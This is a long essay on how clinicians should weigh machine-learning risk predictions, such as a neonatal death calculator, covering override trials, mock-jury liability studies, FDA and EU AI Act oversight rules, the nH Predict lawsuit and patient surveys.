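None of these trials randomly assigned clinicians to different rules for overriding a model. In such a trial, every clinician would see the prediction. One group could override it freely, while the other would have to follow it unless they could write down a fact that the model does not use, such as a malformation on a scan. If the second group's patients did better, hospitals would have a reason to restrict overrides.

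Such a trial would need to be large, because the rule matters only when clinician and model disagree. Suppose they disagree about 10% of patients, and following the model in those cases would cut deaths from 10% to 8%. If 5% of all patients die, a trial that randomised everyone would need about 365,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial that randomised patients only after a disagreement would need to randomise about 6,400, out of some 64,000 screened.

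The efficient design is harder to defend ethically. A consultant who believes that a baby has an even chance of living could be randomly assigned to follow a model that disagrees with her. Ethics committees generally allow randomisation when experts as a group do not know which option is better, even if the treating doctor has a preference. That condition could hold here, since nobody has shown whether consultants or models are right more often when they disagree. But the consultant also has a duty to the baby, and no trial could require her to ignore a clear danger.

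Researchers could start with milder rules that leave the decision with the clinician. They could randomise whether she must give a reason for an override, consult a colleague, or record her own estimate before she sees the model's. In the heart-rate trial, staff could have followed one of two agreed responses to a rising score, such as immediate blood tests or hourly examinations. With either response, hospitals would have learned more about how to use the monitor.

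### Trials of predictions used to stop treatment

No published trial appears to have randomised whether doctors and parents see a model's estimate before they decide whether to withdraw a newborn's treatment. In the trials above, a false alarm usually led to a blood test, a recall for more scans or unnecessary intensive care, but if a false prediction leads to withdrawal, a baby who could have lived dies.

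Choosing which outcome to measure would also be difficult. Suppose the model's figures are right, and parents who see them choose comfort care more often. More babies in that group will die, although each family may have made the choice that fits its values. A trial that counted only deaths would record this as harm. Researchers could measure how well parents understood the odds, how long babies who died had spent in intensive care, or whether parents later regretted their decision. None of these would show whether the figures were right; for example, parents who wrongly believed that their baby had no chance might feel no regret.

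Doctors could find out how many of the untreated babies would have lived only by treating some of them against their parents' wishes or by letting chance decide who was treated. No ethics committee should allow either. Researchers can get less biased figures from hospitals that already treat every baby actively, although those hospitals may have more practice and better results than the parents' own hospital.

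A more acceptable trial would randomise hospitals to introduce a calculator at different times, and leave every decision with parents and staff. Staff could record their own estimate before seeing the calculator's, and offer a few days of treatment before anyone discussed withdrawal. Consent would still be a problem. When the heart-rate trial began, the University of Virginia's ethics board let researchers enrol babies without asking their parents, and the team began asking for consent only after enrolling 186. The board could allow this because the trial only displayed an extra number. In a trial about withdrawing treatment, a mother in labour at 24 weeks would have to decide whether to join, perhaps only hours before deciding about her baby's treatment.

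## Surveys, mock juries and legal texts: who answers to the patient

Parents deciding about a baby's treatment expect the consultant to answer for her advice. If she gives them the model's 80%, she is responsible for a figure she may be unable to explain. She can explain her own estimate of 50% by describing what she saw at the bedside, but if she gives that instead and the outcome is bad, a lawyer may ask why she set aside the hospital's software.

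Clinicians worry about being blamed both for following a tool and for overriding it. In the interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one physician asked how to defend an AI-supported decision in court. Another thought that a psychiatrist who trusted the machine would still be at fault if the patient died. Of the 20 professionals in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, three feared the legal consequences of not following a tool's recommendation, while two thought a tool could help them justify their decisions. A psychiatrist in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* said that, with no law on who is liable, every AI-assisted decision felt "like standing on sand".

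Interviews can show what clinicians fear, but not how courts would rule. Few courts have decided such a case, so most of the evidence comes from experiments in which members of the public act as jurors.

### Rejecting advice in front of a jury

Legal scholars had predicted that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual advice from AI, because the law favours standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this in March 2020 and analysed answers from 1,356 US adults. Each read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI system about her chemotherapy. The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose. In every version, the treatment harmed her. Participants then rated, from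 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher rating meant less blame.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German judges rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints, while American juries choose between experts hired by the two sides. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the woman received:

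| | Standard dose, as AI advised | Standard dose, against AI's advice | Unusual dose, as AI advised | Unusual dose, against AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The physicians' 6.07 appears in print as 60.07, an obvious slip on a 7-point scale.)

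In 2020, following the AI added 1.2 points whichever dose the woman received, and giving the standard dose added 0.7 points whether or not the AI had advised it. The doctor who gave a nonstandard dose against the AI's advice was therefore the most exposed to blame. By 2023, following the AI added only 0.4 points among US adults. The effect was still positive, but its size is a poor guide to what a jury would do now.

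Both studies report "equivalent" ratings for accepting and rejecting unusual advice, which means only that the ratings probably differed by less than half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points. Yet among US adults in 2023, the ratings for accepting and rejecting standard advice differed by 0.7 points, and Tacconelli and colleagues treat that difference as important.

When participants judged a doctor who rejected the advice, they also knew that the woman had come to harm, and they never saw an override that saved someone. Real juries see only failed overrides too, because nobody sues over a successful one. A doctor whose overrides are mostly right can still expect legal trouble over the few that fail.

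For a baby born at 24 weeks, intensive care and comfort care may both be standard. If jurors judged the consultant as these participants judged the oncologist, disagreeing with the model would be the main thing that could count against her.

### Radiologists who miss what the software found

Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge two invented lawsuits against radiologists, in a study they published in 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives results for one lawsuit, in which a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain:

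| What participants read about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% |
| It missed the bleed too | 50% |
| It missed the bleed too, and its error rate for negative results was given | about 33% |
| It found the bleed | nearly 75% |

Agreeing with a mistaken program helped the radiologist's defence only a little, but disagreeing with a correct one weakened it greatly. Bernstein thinks people assume that AI is always right, and sympathize more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know its error rates. The 33% figure does not test that explanation directly, because it concerns a radiologist who agreed with the program. Those participants may instead have reasoned that a bleed must be hard to see if a program that rarely misses one has missed it.

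The results do not show that deferring to the program lowers legal risk in general. A radiologist who sees a bleed that the program missed runs little risk by reporting it, because a false alarm seldom leads to a lawsuit. Her legally safest policy is to report an abnormality whenever she or the program detects one, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Grayson Baird, a co-author, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that such caution leads to extra tests and anxiety for patients.

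In a 2026 study, the same team then varied whether the radiologist looked at the scan before seeing the program's result. All 282 participants read that the program had flagged the scan and the radiologist had wrongly found no bleed. Nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty of care when she had looked at the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53% when she had also looked at it beforehand. If the two groups were equal in size, the uncertainty interval for the difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points.

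This gives hospitals a legal reason to have clinicians decide first, beyond the reasons from the experiments on advice. But the patient suffered the same injury in both versions, and a careless second reading would look much like a careful one in the records. The study also doesn't show whether reading twice helps a radiologist when the program misses the abnormality too, as AJMC (2026) points out.

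### US device law and the clinician's own check

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device. The software must be for health professionals and must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

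The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its interpretation of the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued in January 2026. To make independent review possible, the agency recommends that developers list the software's inputs, describe in plain language how they built and tested it, and show relevant facts about the patient, noting anything important that is unknown. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, think the new version calls for less detail than the 2022 version, which will please companies that want to keep their methods secret.

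A consultant could use this information to review the model's inputs and record, but not to work out whether 80% was right for this baby.

The FDA also considers how urgent the decision is, because it thinks people over-rely on automated advice more when they have no time to weigh other information. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a presentation for industry, gives two examples of software that predicts death. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules for a program that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, if doctors use it for planning and shared decisions. It will regulate a program that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate treatment.

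The FDA might regulate the baby's model as a device because his parents have only hours to decide, even though the model uses just a few recorded facts, such as the transplant program. Nobody can be sure, because Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency has not defined "time-critical" and that the guidance never mentions AI. A calculator for parents to use by themselves would not qualify for the exemption from device regulation.

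In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the law firm Cooley objects that the FDA cites only a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute on automation bias. The citation is thin, but later experiments with doctors support the general concern. They offer less support for the claim about urgency, since harmful changes of mind became larger but no more common when pathologists worked against a countdown.

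A hospital may still use software that the FDA regulates, provided the developer has met the agency's requirements. When software is exempt, clinicians have to do much of the checking that the FDA would otherwise do. Congress wrote the exemption for software that clinicians do not primarily rely on, so the exemption is a poor fit for a model whose record would justify deferring to it.

### EU law on oversight and on scores that decide

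The EU's AI Act addresses the same problem through software design. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias (which the article names), and disregard or reverse the output in any particular case. Under Article 26, a hospital must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

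These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in regulated products, including many medical devices. It is less clear that the Act would cover a simple regression such as PremOutcome if an EU hospital used it.

Article 14 protects a clinician's ability to override a model but doesn't specify when to use it. Software could comply even if a doctor using it overrides a good model every day or never overrides a bad one.

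A ruling from outside medicine concerns people who could disregard a score but don't. The EU's data-protection law restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the Court of Justice considered the case of a woman refused a loan after a bank received her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Had the court accepted SCHUFA's argument, the woman might have been unable to get an explanation from either company, since the bank might not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA could say it had made no decision.

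If the staff of a neonatal unit almost always followed a score, the score might count as the decision even if a doctor signed off on it. How far the ruling applies to hospitals is unsettled, and in the hypothetical case the parents make the decision.

In 2025 the same court ruled that a person in such a case is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result, and that a complex formula is not enough. Telling her how different data about her would have changed the result may be enough. PremOutcome already offers something similar by showing how steroids and a different hospital would have changed a baby's predicted risk.

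### Malpractice: relying on a tool and departing from it

In the United States and Germany, an injured patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury, as Tacconelli and colleagues explain. Courts used to judge a breach mostly by what doctors customarily did, but now give more weight to what a competent doctor would do in the circumstances.

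Under this standard, neither following a tool nor departing from it is automatically negligent. A consultant who relied on the model would have to show that a competent colleague might have relied on it for this baby. Her case would be stronger if she had checked that the inputs were correct and that researchers had tested the model on similar babies. If she departed from it, she would need a reason that another neonatologist could recognise, such as a bedside finding recorded in the notes. If using a proven tool became customary, doctors who ignored it could also be found negligent. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State found eye doctors negligent for not giving a young patient a cheap, harmless glaucoma test, even though few eye doctors gave it to people of her age. Other courts have rarely followed that decision.

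Causation may be harder to prove. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* points out that a program's opacity makes it hard to show how an error arose. The baby faces a further obstacle, because in England a patient must show that better care would probably have prevented the harm. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a late diagnosis had cut a man's chance of surviving cancer from 42% to 25%, and he lost because he would probably not have survived even with a prompt diagnosis.

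Suppose the parents choose comfort care after a careless prediction put their son's risk of death at 80%. If the true risk was 50%, they could not show that he would probably have lived. If nobody could prove the prediction wrong, the hospital could use the same 80% to argue that he would have died anyway. Some US states let families claim for a lost chance of survival.

Court decisions offer little guidance. Tacconelli and colleagues say there are too few negligence cases involving medical AI to study. In 2024 Michelle Mello and Neel Guha reviewed about 50 US court decisions on injuries involving software, but most concerned older kinds of program. No published verdict appears to have depended on whether a clinician was right to follow or override a machine-learning prediction. Such disputes may have left no public record, because most malpractice claims settle out of court.

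New EU rules may make it easier to sue the developer. They treat software as a product and apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A court may presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known US lawsuit over a health prediction model is about an insurer's staff. The model, nH Predict, estimates how long an older patient will need care, for example in a nursing home, after leaving hospital. A subsidiary of UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, developed it. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth.

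They allege that UnitedHealth used the predictions to stop paying for care that patients' doctors recommended, and that employees risked discipline if they departed from the predictions. The news site STAT had reported that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. The company says nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow the rules of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans.

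The complaint also alleges an error rate of 90%, which is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal, or two in every 1,000 whom UnitedHealth refuses. Patients with the strongest cases are probably the most likely to appeal, so the reversal rate is very weak evidence about the other 998.

In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let the families pursue those for breach of contract and bad faith. Those remaining claims rely partly on policy documents that said clinical staff would make coverage decisions. The judge did not find the allegations true, and no court appears to have done so since.

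If they are true, a case manager could have lost her job for overriding a prediction because she saw that a patient still could not climb stairs, which is the kind of fact that justifies an override. In 2024 Medicare's administrators told insurers that they may use software to help predict the length of a stay, but may not end coverage on the basis of a prediction alone.

### What patients and parents want to be told

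Dhruv Khullar and colleagues asked 926 US adults about medical AI in 2019. About 95% said it was very or somewhat important to be told if AI had played a big role in their diagnosis or treatment. About 70% would be uncomfortable with a diagnosis from a program that was right 90% of the time but could not explain its results. For a 2025 study, Felix Busch and colleagues surveyed nearly 14,000 hospital patients in 43 countries. About 70% preferred explainable AI and 73% wanted doctors to lead the decision, even if accuracy was slightly lower.

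Survey respondents can easily accept "a slight cost in accuracy" when they aren't told how many patients would die as a result. In 2021, Thomas Ploug and colleagues got closer to a real choice by having about 1,000 Danes choose between hospitals whose AI differed in several ways. Their choices depended most on whether a doctor kept final responsibility, more than on whether the system could explain its advice.

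The public also tends to blame the doctor for harm in AI-assisted care, while doctors more often blame developers and institutions, according to surveys cited in *From Assistance to Autonomy*. Parents who assume the consultant is responsible for the 80% figure may not realise that she regards it as the software's.

There is less evidence about parents. In 2020 Bryan Sisk and colleagues published a survey of 804 parents about AI in children's medicine. Parents were less open to the technology if they cared most about shared decision-making, and more open if they cared most about the quality of care. None of these surveys asked parents of extremely premature babies about a prediction of death. The nearest evidence is from PremOutcome's two focus groups, in which parents wanted to know which factors had raised their baby's risk.

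### What the consultant can honestly say

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant. An obstetrician had not told a pregnant woman with diabetes of the 9% to 10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth, partly because she thought the woman would then choose a caesarean. By the same reasoning, the consultant should tell the parents about the model's 80% even though she disagrees with it, because it would change the decision for some parents.

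The consultant can first tell the parents that of 100 babies with the same recorded facts who received intensive care, about 80 would be expected to die and 20 to live. She can then explain where and when researchers tested the model, and whether it has since predicted too many deaths. If nobody has tested it in her hospital, the parents should know that. She can also list the facts the model uses and say that it has no information about how their son has behaved since birth. If she puts his chance of survival at 50% because he is unusually vigorous, she can tell them that too, and add that nobody has recorded how often she is right about babies like him.

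If she follows the model, she can't honestly present the 80% as her own bedside judgement or claim that the model is known to predict newborn deaths better than consultants do. She could say that she knows nothing about their son that would justify a different figure. She can give this reason for her advice without knowing how the network calculated the risk.

### Does a human's final say protect anyone?

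Many ethicists think that accountability requires a human to make the final decision. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, argue that software cannot be responsible for a patient because it does not understand right and wrong and cannot respond to suffering. They want clinical judgement to take priority over a program's output, and hospitals never to force clinicians to accept that output. But they concede that refusing to use a proven tool without a good reason would be a professional failure.

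Their argument is stronger for decisions about treatment than for estimates of risk. Somebody has to weigh a small chance of survival against weeks of intensive care, and software isn't entitled to do that for a family, however accurate its predictions have been. But this doesn't mean that a doctor's estimate of the risk should override a more accurate one.

The opposing view is that human review often provides no real check. In 2022 the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, and that the policies make flawed algorithms look safe. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for a system they barely control. If a doctor approves all 1,000 of a model's predictions and 50 are wrong, her review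 has not made the patients any safer, but she can now be blamed for the 50 errors.

In 2023, for example, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. Nobody can review a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, even if she has the authority to reject the computer's suggestion.

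Oversight can also weaken without anyone changing the rules. In *Beyond the Algorithm*, a study of AI in African health care, Mussie (2026) worries that practitioners will defer to software because it seems objective or has the institution's backing, even when they have reasons to question it. They would remain accountable for decisions based on reasoning they did not control. The World Health Organization says humans should keep "full control" over medical decisions, and Mussie argues that this must include a real ability to question the output.

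Telling doctors that they are responsible may not be enough to make them check an AI's advice properly. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, gave 96 physicians ten written cases and advice from the language model GPT-5.2. Physicians who read that they bore full responsibility got 59.6% of the diagnoses right, about the same as the control group's 59.2%. Those who read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers got 49.6%, although chance could explain that drop. Physicians who were reminded of their responsibility whenever they disagreed with the AI did best, at 71.7%.

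The experiment is only a first indication, because it had 24 physicians in each group, no real patients, and no legal consequences attached to the "responsibility". But the physicians who saw these reminders changed their diagnoses more often than the controls and ended up more accurate, so they were not simply defending their first answers. A prompt at the point of disagreement takes little effort to add, and hospitals could test it on real wards.

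A consultant's final say can protect a baby if she has time to examine him, knows which facts the model used, and can depart from its figure without being punished. But some errors cannot be detected at the bedside. A consultant who sees a few such babies a year could not notice that a model overstates the risk for babies of Black mothers, as PremOutcome did in its tests. The developer and the hospital have to look for such errors and should answer to the parents for them.
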